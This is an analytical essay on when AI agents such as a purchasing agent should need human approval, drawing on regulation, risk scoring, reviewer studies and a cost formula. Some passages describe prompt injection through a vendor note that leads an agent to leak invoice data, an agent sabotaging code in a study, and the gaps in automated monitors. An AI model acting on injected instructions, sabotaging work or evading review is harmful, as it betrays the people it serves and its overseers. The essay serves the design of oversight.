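According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, the Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* recommends that organisations define checkpoints requiring human approval, particularly before sensitive actions. It lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that the user has set. The unusual-behaviour trigger is a useful addition to the tiers that AWS proposes because it could catch a small, otherwise routine payment sent at three in the morning to a supplier the firm has never used.

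The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio and colleagues, drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. According to its companion report on agents, people can't approve every step of a long task. The report recommends human approval at defined points, depending on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, along with monitoring and batch reviews. Firms could relax these requirements as an agent proves reliable. The report leaves the thresholds to deployers, the organisations that put an agent to use, and doesn't specify, for example, how many correct payments would justify raising a limit from $5,000 to $10,000.

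American policy is less settled. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for a user to keep real-time records of what they do. Fortune reports that it would also direct the standards agency NIST to identify or develop ways of verifying that the user delegated authority. These measures would help after a disputed purchase, but they don't specify which purchases need approval. Under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments, minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards may or may not cover when an agent must ask for approval.

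| Rule or guidance | What it asks of people | Number for approval |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to oversee, override and stop a high-risk system | No amount; two people for certain biometric matches |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and those beyond the user's limits | None in the four triggers |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Decide at points chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity | None |
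| FINRA's 2027 report | Hold clear authority to shut an agent down | None among the safeguards that Almazora lists |
| White House accord | Standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | Not yet known |
| AdCP, a private standard | Approve purchases above the agent's authority | The advertiser chooses |

### Should regulation contain the number?

Governments have put spending thresholds into law before. In 1994 the US Congress let federal officials make purchases below $2,500 without competitive quotes and use simplified procedures below $100,000. As Rijo explains, the government adjusts both thresholds for inflation, and a rule published in August 2025 raised them to $15,000 and $350,000. The same thresholds cover agencies with very different budgets, and an official can tell immediately which procedure applies.

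There is a good argument for treating agents similarly. Customers dislike interruptions, so a company whose agent asks for many approvals could lose business to one whose agent asks for fewer. A legal minimum would hold all companies to the same standard. Consumers would benefit most, because a broker has staff and trading records to help it choose a limit, while someone connecting an agent to a bank account may accept whatever the app suggests.

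But purchasing thresholds work partly because the government is writing rules for its own spending. A $15,000 threshold for all agents would be too high for a household and too low for an advertising agency that buys television spots, just as a single credit limit wouldn't suit every broker's customers. It also wouldn't cover deleted records or careless emails, and some firms might assume that anything outside the rule was safe. Lawmakers would struggle to keep the number current because the right limit depends partly on agents' reliability, which is changing quickly.

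For businesses, as with the trading limits discussed earlier, it seems sensible for the firm to choose the amount and the regulator to set rules for maintaining it. Regulators could put numbers in those rules, as AdCP does for advertising in sensitive areas such as housing, lending and employment, where a person must review every decision. To switch that review off, the firm needs an approval less than 24 hours old, the approver's email address and a written reason of at least 20 characters. The 24-hour limit usefully prevents an old approval from covering a new campaign. The minimum length for the reason is much less useful, since "approved by manager." has 20 characters and meets it.

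For consumers, a numerical default looks more reasonable. A regulator might require payment agents to ask about any purchase over $100, and about every purchase once the week's total reaches $300, unless the customer chooses other limits. (These amounts are illustrative.) Wealthier customers could raise the limits, and people who never opened the settings would still have some protection. The regulator would have to require more than one click to raise a limit, because otherwise sellers would probably put a button for it on the first screen.

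## Can an agent's actions be measured the way orders are?

Payments can mostly be measured the way orders are. A purchasing agent's other actions usually involve something that can be counted, such as the number of people an email reaches, but the count is often a poor measure of the harm.

### What makes an order easy to limit

Five properties make it easy for a broker to limit an order. Its size is measured in one unit, money. A public price shows whether the order's price is plausible. The format is standard, so software can find the quantity. The broker knows whose order it is, and the order can't reach the market without passing through the broker's controls. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) recommends that fixed software checks cover a trading agent's identity, price, notional value, borrowing, venue, instrument and freshness, all of which software can read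 or look up.

The purchasing agent's actions have some of the same properties:

| Property of an order | Payment | Email | Record edit | Access change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | Money | Recipients | Records or fields | None |
| Reference price | The invoice and past bills | None | The old value or a source document | What colleagues in the same job have |
| Standard format | Yes | For the recipients, not the message | Yes | Usually |
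| Known owner | The firm, but perhaps not the employee | Same | Same | Same |
| Single checkpoint | The bank, if the agent has one way to pay | The mail server, but not web forms or chat | One per database | One per system |

A payment has no public reference price, but a firm can often use its own records instead. Finder's report, carried by the radio station K99.1FM as *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), describes a trading bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. Almost any limit based on past tips would have caught this error.

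The owner can be hard to establish. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a survey in which only 28 percent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. A firm that can't tell which employee is behind a payment can't set limits for each employee the way a broker sets them for each customer.

Surapani and colleagues found no standard that makes every agent's tool calls pass an independent check. They note that a check close to the model has access to the task but is easier to bypass, while a check close to the bank or database is hard to bypass but may only have access to a valid login. A check at the bank is often enough for a payment limit, because the request includes the amount, but judging an email requires knowing what the employee asked for.

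### Measures for actions without a price

The number of records changed is probably the easiest measure to collect. It reflects harm well when the records matter about equally, since mistakenly deleting 3,000 supplier records is much worse than deleting three. It fails when one field matters far more than the rest. Suppose the agent adds a country code to a thousand phone numbers and changes one supplier's bank account because of a fraudulent email. If the firm pays that supplier $40,000 a month and nobody notices for two months, the bank account edit costs $80,000, while the phone number edits cost very little even if they are all wrong.

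The count misses what *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond to risk, calls system dependency, meaning how much else relies on the thing the agent changes. A personal draft has almost no dependants, while a company-wide email template has many. The firm could estimate dependency by counting the payments that use a field, which would put bank accounts far above phone numbers.

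The number of people reached is a good measure of an action's impact when the agent repeats the same mistake. Sending the wrong delivery date to one supplier takes a phone call to fix, but sending it to 900 could disrupt a week's deliveries. The measure works less well when the messages differ. The agent can safely tell all 900 suppliers that the office is closed on Friday, but an email to just one of them can commit the firm to buying 10,000 laptops.

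A measure of data sensitivity would rightly rate an email containing employees' bank details as more dangerous than one containing a product catalogue. It is less reliable when an agent combines pieces of information that are harmless on their own. A delivery schedule and a parts list might together reveal an unannounced product, though nobody labelled either file as sensitive. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in the work they reviewed that limits how much information an agent may combine, given its task.

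The firm can rank access changes by what each permission allows. Administrator rights over the payment system are plainly more dangerous than permission to read one folder. But some permissions are more dangerous than they sound. An agent with permission to read a mailbox could use it to enter other accounts if the mailbox receives password-reset links.

The time and cost to undo an action may be the most useful of these measures, because hours and dollars apply to every kind of action. Restoring a deleted record might take ten minutes from a backup or a week from old paperwork. But Shang and colleagues distinguish restoring the data from undoing the consequences. A firm can delete confidential information it posted publicly, but can't make people forget it. Correcting a delivery address takes a minute only if the lorry hasn't left. The measure can also exaggerate harm, since permanently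 deleting temporary files is irreversible but usually harmless.

Test results are a reason not to leave these judgments to the agent. Shang and colleagues changed one feature of a scenario at a time and compared the models' next steps. Of 86 cases that models had first handled safely, 45 became unsafe when the researchers removed the review before the action. When they increased the number of people or things affected, 14 of 78 became unsafe. In one scenario, models that had held back customers' personal data shared it once the user had approved sharing in advance and become unavailable. Some people would call that following instructions, and a panel of language models graded the results, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, the firm should use software outside the agent to count recipients and records.

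### Combining measures into a risk score

A risk score combines several measures into one number or level. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) uses five levels, based on an action's scope, reversibility and data sensitivity. Level 1 is for tools that only read, and level 5 is for large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe loss of privacy. Three language models rate each tool from its name and description, and a person reviews the rating if the models differ by two levels or more. Sorting thousands of tools this way takes little work but, like the tool lists described earlier, the score doesn't account for the size of a payment.

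The formula matters as much as the ratings. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, score whole agents at financial institutions. *I* is the possible impact, from 1 to 10, and *A* is the agent's autonomy, from 1 to 5. *T* is a weighted count of its tools, in which an internal read-only tool counts 0.5 and an irreversible one, such as a wire transfer, counts 5. Simply adding *I* × *A* to *T* gives a harmless document indexer with 60 read-only tools a score of 32, because the tools alone contribute 30. The authors therefore cap *T* at 20 and use:

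score = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

The indexer has an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1, so it scores 9.2, below the 28.5 needed for the top risk tier. An agent that executes trades scores 35.2, above that threshold.

Even with the cap, the number of tools alone can raise an agent's tier, although the authors say it never can. An agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 5 gets 21 points before its tools count. It scores 21.4 with two read-only tools, which keeps it in the middle tier, but forty would raise its score to 29 and move it to the top tier.

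Cut-offs are also less dependable than rankings. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) scored 13 open-source agents with two formulas. The rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the authors concluded that people need to calibrate the boundaries between risk categories. Their main formula put only one agent in the "high" band and none in "critical", although seven of the 13 combined considerable autonomy with high-risk tools. A score therefore seems more useful for ordering a manager's review than for deciding what to leave out of it.

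### Why a score should not replace prohibitions

Surapani and colleagues recommend that a score for a single action weigh five things: the action itself, what it affects, whether untrusted content influenced it, how clearly someone delegated the authority, and whether it departs from normal behaviour. Suppose the purchasing firm rates each from 0 to 4, adds them up, and sends any total of 10 or more to the manager. (The ratings are illustrative.)

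| Proposed action | Action | Resource | Untrusted influence | Delegation | Behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the monthly rent | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Pay a new supplier named in an unexpected email | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Email the payment system's password to a regular supplier | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The second payment goes to the manager, as it should. The password goes out without review, because three low ratings offset two very high ones. The firm could lower the cut-off to 9, but it would then review more harmless actions, and another dangerous action might still total only 8.

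Surapani and colleagues therefore say that a score must not replace fixed checks for rules that the firm considers non-negotiable. For example, a firm might forbid sending personal data to an outside domain without explicit approval, whatever the score. The score would only determine whether an action that the rules permit needs extra approval or more detailed logging. This seems right, because adding risks together makes sense only if a firm would accept more of one risk in return for less of another, and no firm wants to accept a higher risk of exposing its passwords in return for a lower risk elsewhere.

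*AgentTrust* (2026) rates an action as at least "high" risk if it can't be undone without outside help, such as a backup. Wider scope and contact with passwords or keys raise the rating further, and the method always blocks sending a credential out. It also blocks anything rated "high", which would include most payments, so it suits an agent that edits files much better than one that buys things.

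### The case for trading-style limits

A cap on order value can catch an order far outside the normal range, even though it doesn't measure harm precisely or show whether a trade is wise. A firm can set the same kind of limit on any agent action it can count. If an agent that normally edits 20 records a day starts on 4,000, something has probably gone wrong, whatever the records contain.

The method doesn't depend on money either. The European rules also cap the number of messages a firm sends and block traders from instruments they aren't permitted to trade. FIA recommends localised pre-trade controls, rather than credit controls, as the main protection against accidental trading. So a limit can be useful without measuring what the customer can afford to lose.

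Several proposals apply these ideas to AI agents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) cites American and European trading rules and recommends that trading agents plan within explicit risk budgets. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) implements the Market Access Rule in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, and treats capital thresholds and price parameters as axioms that the agent can't change. The paper goes too far in promising proof that erroneous orders can't reach the market. Most of Citigroup's mistaken orders in 2022 were below its $2 billion limit per stock, so they would have satisfied a proof based on that limit.

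*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes tiered, market-inspired circuit breakers for networks of agents. These would halt activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold and refer the halt for analysis. The paper doesn't rely on thresholds alone, because it also proposes that people verify agents' financial transactions and external communications before these affect real systems.

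Most of this borrowing has yet to be put into practice. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI agents in financial markets, finds that researchers often mention position limits and kill switches but rarely describe them in enough detail for others to reproduce them.

### The case against them

An agent's harms come in different units, and no market converts one into another. Suppose the purchasing agent pays $3,000, sends 40 emails, edits 12 records and gains access to one folder in one day. To test the total against a single limit, the firm would have to decide how many dollars an email or a folder is worth. A broker can add orders for two different shares because both have prices, but the firm would mostly be guessing at its conversion rates.

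The same action can also be right or wrong depending on its context, which a count of actions doesn't show. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of deleting an email. Whether this is appropriate depends on what the email contains, whether the user wants to clear out rubbish or erase something sensitive, and whether the account is personal or for work.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) proposes four tests that involve no quantities. Somebody with authority must have approved the objective, the action must serve it, the instruction must come from a trusted source, and information must stay within its permitted boundaries. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) applies such tests to a request to delete file 13. The request passes all four in one context but fails two in another, where the source had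 no authority and the task was not approved. The purchasing agent would face the second situation if a supplier's invoice contained an instruction to delete a file.

A fixed limit may suit a program with one purpose better than an agent with many. *Sapien* (2026) therefore has a language model write rules for each task from the user's request, and lets those rules depend on earlier steps. If an employee asks only for a comparison of laptop prices, the rules could allow searches and forbid all payments, which is better than allowing any payment up to $5,000. In Tallam's example of a rule that depends on earlier steps, an agent that has read confidential material may not send anything outside the firm for the rest of the session. A model can misunderstand the request when it writes the rules, so the firm would still want a fixed limit as a backup.

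A cap on order size works the same way however a trading agent chose the order. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) argues that the Market Access Rule and its European equivalent don't adequately address systems that change their own strategies and decide how much risk to take. That is a fair criticism of how firms test and supervise such systems, but it is less convincing as a criticism of the limits themselves.

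### Which kind of rule suits which action

Supporters of trading-style limits are right about payments to known suppliers, bulk edits, mass emails and programs stuck in a loop, where an unusual quantity is good evidence of a mistake. Critics are right about the wording of an individual email, a supplier's bank details, deletions without a backup and almost every access change, where a single action can do harm. Payments fall into both groups because $4,800 is ordinary for an old supplier but suspicious for an account whose details changed yesterday.

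The firm can use a category rule for the second group, which sends every action of a certain kind to a person regardless of size. The software has to recognise the kind of action, which is easy for bank details because they have their own field, but much harder for an email that commits the firm to a purchase. Surapani and colleagues recommend tools that distinguish drafts from sent messages, internal from external recipients, and approved addresses from ones the agent has inferred. The firm could go further and give the agent one tool that sends a fixed request for a quote, and another that sends free text to outsiders and always needs approval. The software would then only have to check which tool the agent used.

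A prohibition is stricter than a category rule, because nobody can approve the action for the agent. If it is necessary, an employee has to do it. The software should test prohibitions first, then category rules, and then numeric limits:

| Purchasing agent's action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search catalogues and compare prices | Numeric limit on requests per minute | One search is harmless, but a loop can overload a website |
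| Pay a known supplier's invoice | Numeric limits on each payment and the daily total | Money measures most of the possible loss, and past bills show what is normal |
| Pay a new supplier or a recently changed account | Category rule | The main risk is the wrong recipient, which the amount doesn't reveal |
| Send a standard request for a quote | Numeric limit on recipients | The wording is fixed, so the remaining risk is mostly scale |
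| Send free text to someone outside the firm | Category rule | One sentence can commit the firm to a large purchase |
| Send personal data outside the firm | Category rule | The firm can't reliably get the data back |
| Edit phone numbers and similar details | Numeric limit on records changed | Each mistake is small and easy to correct |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Category rule | Every later payment depends on this one field |
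| Delete records that have a tested backup | Numeric limit on records deleted | The cost of restoring them rises roughly with the number |
| Delete records without a backup | Category rule | A single record may be irreplaceable |
| Gain access to another system | Category rule | The danger depends on what the access makes possible |
| Send a password or login key outside the firm | Prohibition | No purchasing task needs it, and the recipient could act as the firm |
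| Change its own limits, permissions or logs | Prohibition | The agent could remove every other control in this table |

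## How well do people judge what they are asked to approve?

People often approve harmful actions when an agent's software asks them to decide. In four tests published in 2026, reviewers refused between 14 and 76 percent of the harmful or unauthorised actions they saw. The lowest rate came from the test where such actions were rarest, and they are also rare in ordinary work.

### What a high approval rate shows

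Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93 percent.

These figures alone don't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Suppose the purchasing manager receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A manager who refuses only those 10 has a detection rate of 100 percent and approves 99 percent of requests. A manager who refuses 10 legitimate requests and approves all the harmful ones has a detection rate of zero but also approves 99 percent.

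Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it asks them to approve, but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. They are evidently willing to say no, although they may reject a plan just because they want a different approach.

### How habits change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

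That may be a sensible way to supervise coding, but the most common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. Users mostly interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, or because they found the agent slow or excessive. An interruption would also come too late to stop a payment.

In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 64 percent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). The share was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

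Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who weren't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample wasn't representative. Still, a firm probably shouldn't expect a memo about AI risks to make its managers review actions more closely.

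### Tests with harmful requests

A survey can't measure how often people catch harmful requests, because they don't know which ones they missed. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only 143 of them refused the command.

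The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than an employee would. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check. The exact figure therefore deserves some caution, but even if the testers had caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still have missed most of them.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses more than 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. Players missed about a third of the risky commands, but the game was not a controlled study. Runs averaged about ten decisions each, and the game warned players about threats. Some players did well by refusing many commands. About 35 percent caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.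 The game is more useful for comparing types of threat than for predicting how many threats a manager would miss.

Two smaller experiments used everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Some approvals were at most minor mistakes. For example, 30 of the 34 people who reviewed every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 unpaid volunteers requests involving email, documents and procurement. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

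| Test | Reviewers | Harmful or unauthorised share of requests | Share of those refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One request per session | 14% |
| scalex.dev | Players in over 40,000 runs | About 34% | About 66% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people without software backgrounds | 39% | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | 50% | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |

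The tests differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. But the testers who faced a single dangerous command among ordinary ones did far worse than people who faced threats constantly, and older research suggests that the rarity of threats contributed to the difference.

### Older evidence from screening, hospitals and browsers

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that many such misses were hasty responses, which people caught if they could correct their last answer. These findings may not apply to invoices, but the purchasing firm could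 easily hold each approved payment for a few minutes so that the manager could take the approval back.

Hospitals have a similar problem with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of safety alerts. As with agents, an override can be correct, for example when the doctor knows that the patient has safely taken the two drugs together for years.

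People do heed some warnings, however. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent websites. Warnings about a site's security certificate often have an innocent cause, and users clicked through 70 percent of them in Chrome but only 33 percent in Firefox. The browsers differed in several ways, including warning design, so a firm shouldn't assume its reviewers' detection rate is fixed.

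### What a higher threshold can cure

Raising the threshold reduces the number of approval requests. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Some of this decline may be because people who click without reading are more likely to reach 50 prompts. But even early in a session, testers missed about 83 percent, which suggests that reviewers would still miss most dangerous commands if a higher threshold eliminated approval fatigue.

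Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, is more optimistic about sending fewer requests. The simulated reviewer catches everything at first and gets steadily worse after a set number of requests. When that number was 25, escalating all 125 actions let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. Escalating 64 percent of the actions let 42 percent through, even though some dangerous actions skipped review. The simulation shows how more review can be less safe, but it probably overstates the benefit of sending fewer requests, because real reviewers make mistakes from the start. In Yan's short experiment, an automated check cut the prompts from 18 to 10, but people still approved 46 percent of the unauthorised actions, compared with 40 percent when they reviewed everything.

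A higher threshold raises the share of harmful payments in the manager's queue only if it measures something linked to the harm. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 payments are harmful, and a higher threshold sends only the largest 200 to the manager. If the harmful payments are mostly inflated bills, perhaps 8 of the 10 will be among those 200, raising the harmful share from 1 percent to 4 percent. But if they are mostly payments to the wrong account, which can be any size, the manager might see only 2 of them. The share would then stay at 1 percent, and the other 8 would go out without review.

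Raising the threshold reduces the number of requests but doesn't improve the information shown with each one. In scalex.dev's game, the threat players missed most often was the command "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. They approved it 65 percent of the time, although a log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside server. A person with fewer requests to review still couldn't see a changed bank account if the screen left it out.

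Some time pressure can be relieved. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 programmers checking an agent's code, which sometimes contained a hidden defect. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect rather than finding it. Fewer requests would give the purchasing manager more time for each, but wouldn't help if a supplier were on the phone demanding payment.

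In the same study, beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. These figures are rough because the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The firm should therefore send each request to someone who knows the subject, such as an accountant for changed bank details, even if another manager has used the agent longer.

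The firm also cannot rely on reviewers to say when a task is beyond their ability. In 79 percent of the cases where the programmers failed to fix a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### Showing what the action will do

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the approval screen affects reviewers' judgment. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A vendor's note containing hidden instructions leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

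The experiment compared four screens, each with 20 reviewers:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the log | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

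Any firm could copy the first improvement, which only replaces a description with the actual details. The last improvement is less certain, because the difference between the two fullest screens could be due to chance. It also didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of those harmful requests with either screen.

Better screens take longer to read. Reviewing 40 requests a day would take the purchasing manager about 22 minutes with the fullest screen and 11 minutes with the short description. A manager with 400 requests a day would probably stop reading the details, so a better screen works best with a threshold that limits the number of requests.

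Approvers can see the effects of some actions before they approve them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a command in an isolated copy of the computer, so that an approver can judge what the command did. The purchasing firm could do this with a bulk edit of supplier records. It can't test a payment this way, but it can show the approver the account number beside the one it used last time.

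A clearer display can also make people too sure of themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of presenting an agent's finished work. In its final study, which had only 12 participants, the design that helped people find errors faster also raised their false confidence.

### Approving a plan or a batch

If the manager approves a plan once, the agent can carry out many steps without asking again. The 39 percent rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people engage with them. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that people who approve only a high-level plan can't catch mistakes in the details of a step, and that if they see every step, they may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

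The two methods work better together if software does the detailed checking. The manager could make one decision, approving a plan to pay twelve named suppliers on Friday, with the amount and account for each. The software would then hold any payment that differed from the plan, such as $48,000 instead of $4,800, and send it back to the manager for approval.

The experiments described here didn't test batch review, like the twenty-payment batches suggested earlier, so the case for it is mostly common sense. The firm could require a separate decision on each new supplier or changed account to avoid the kind of one-click approval that failed at Citigroup.

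### Letting another model look first

Anthropic also gave auto mode, its automated check, the same dangerous commands it had shown the testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89 percent. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. More careful reviewers might have raised it much more.

The model did slightly worse on real cases. Anthropic reported in an earlier post that the model missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which the agent exceeded what the user had authorised, and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. All of these figures come from the company that sells the product and concern coding, so a firm would need to run its own test on payments.

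Companies are nevertheless adopting such checks quickly. Wang, Li and Tian's survey, which ran to April 2026, found none in 21 systems. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Cursor has launched a similar feature. Gomes and McPeak, who announced it, give approval fatigue as a reason.

A model can also screen actions so that harmful ones make up a larger share of what a person reviews. Suppose 10 of the purchasing agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, and the model has the error rates from Anthropic's earlier post. It would block about 8 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. If the manager reviewed only those 48, about one in six would be harmful, up from one in a thousand. The other 2 harmful actions would go through, so the firm should still send its most dangerous categories, such as changed bank details, straight to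 a person.

In *Coding With "Enemy"*, more than 100 developers each worked with an agent on a task lasting about five hours, and 94 percent failed to detect that it was sabotaging the code. When a safety monitor warned them, 56 percent still accepted the malicious code. The person approving an agent's actions therefore shouldn't be able to dismiss a model's warning too easily.

### Testing the reviewer

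A firm can measure how often its reviewers catch harmful requests by planting some. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing reviewers incorrect proposals that the software will block even if they are approved. It also suggests recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. Those records are easier to collect, but a firm needs the planted cases to find out what its reviewers miss.

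The purchasing firm would need a fair number of fake invoices to estimate how often the manager catches them. If the manager catches 3 of 10, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 7 to 65 percent. If the manager catches 30 of 100, the range narrows to about 21 to 40 percent. The fakes should also resemble the mistakes the firm fears, such as a familiar supplier with one digit changed in its account number, because a test that uses only absurd invoices will overstate how well the manager catches realistic ones.

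Planted cases may improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it. In a 2007 follow-up to the baggage experiment, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when targets became rare again. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 28 percent of hidden defects in the first round and, after seeing their results, 51 percent in the second. Practice alone could explain some of the gain.

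The effect of seeing an obvious failure may fade quickly. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that a few fake invoices every week would do more good than a large test once a year.

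## How can a threshold be calculated and adjusted?

A firm can calculate an approval threshold by comparing the cost of a review with the loss that the review is likely to prevent. The result depends heavily on how often the agent makes harmful mistakes and how many of them the reviewer catches. Both can change, and the firm should adjust the threshold when they do.

### When a review is worth its cost

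The calculation uses six quantities. (The example values are illustrative.)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the action is harmful | 0.001 |
| *L* | Loss the firm can't undo if a harmful action goes ahead | To be found |
| *d* | Detection rate | 0.7 |
| *c* | Cost of a review, including delay | $5 |
| *f* | Chance that the reviewer refuses a good action | 0.02 |
| *B* | Value lost when that happens | $200 |

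If the purchasing agent acts without a review, the firm expects to lose *p* × *L*. If a manager reviews the action first, the firm always pays *c*. It still loses *L* when the action is harmful and the manager misses it, and it loses *B* when the manager refuses a good action. The expected cost with a review is therefore:

*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

The review is worthwhile when this is less than *p* × *L*, which simplifies to:

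*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review. With the example values, the left side is 0.0007 × *L* and the right side is about $9, so the manager should review an action when *L* is more than about $12,850.

The firm's current threshold is $5,000. With the other values unchanged, that would be right only if about 1 payment in 390 were harmful, instead of 1 in 1,000. Running the formula backwards like this is a useful check, because a manager who can't estimate *p* may still know whether 1 in 390 is plausible.

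*L* can differ from the size of the payment. If the bank usually recovers 40 percent of a mistaken payment, a loss of $12,850 corresponds to a payment of about $21,400. The formula also works for actions without a price if the firm can estimate the damage. Suppose rebuilding a deleted supplier record costs $300 and deletions are harmful as often as payments. The agent should then ask before it deletes 43 or more records at once.

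Almost half of the $9 comes from good payments that the manager wrongly refuses, and the rest from the review itself. If employees could quickly appeal a refusal, *B* might fall from $200 to $20, which would lower the threshold to about $7,700 and make it worthwhile to review smaller payments.

The chance of harm also differs between kinds of payment. If 2 percent of payments to recently changed accounts are harmful, the threshold for them is only about $640. Most invoices would exceed that, which supports a rule that sends all payments to recently changed accounts to a person.

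### How the threshold affects the reviewer

If too many requests reduce the manager's detection rate from 0.7 to 0.3, the calculated threshold rises to about $30,000. At 0.14, the rate Anthropic's paid testers achieved, it would be about $64,000. A less attentive reviewer prevents less loss for the same cost, so the formula sends fewer payments to review, even though the payments that skip review are no safer than before.

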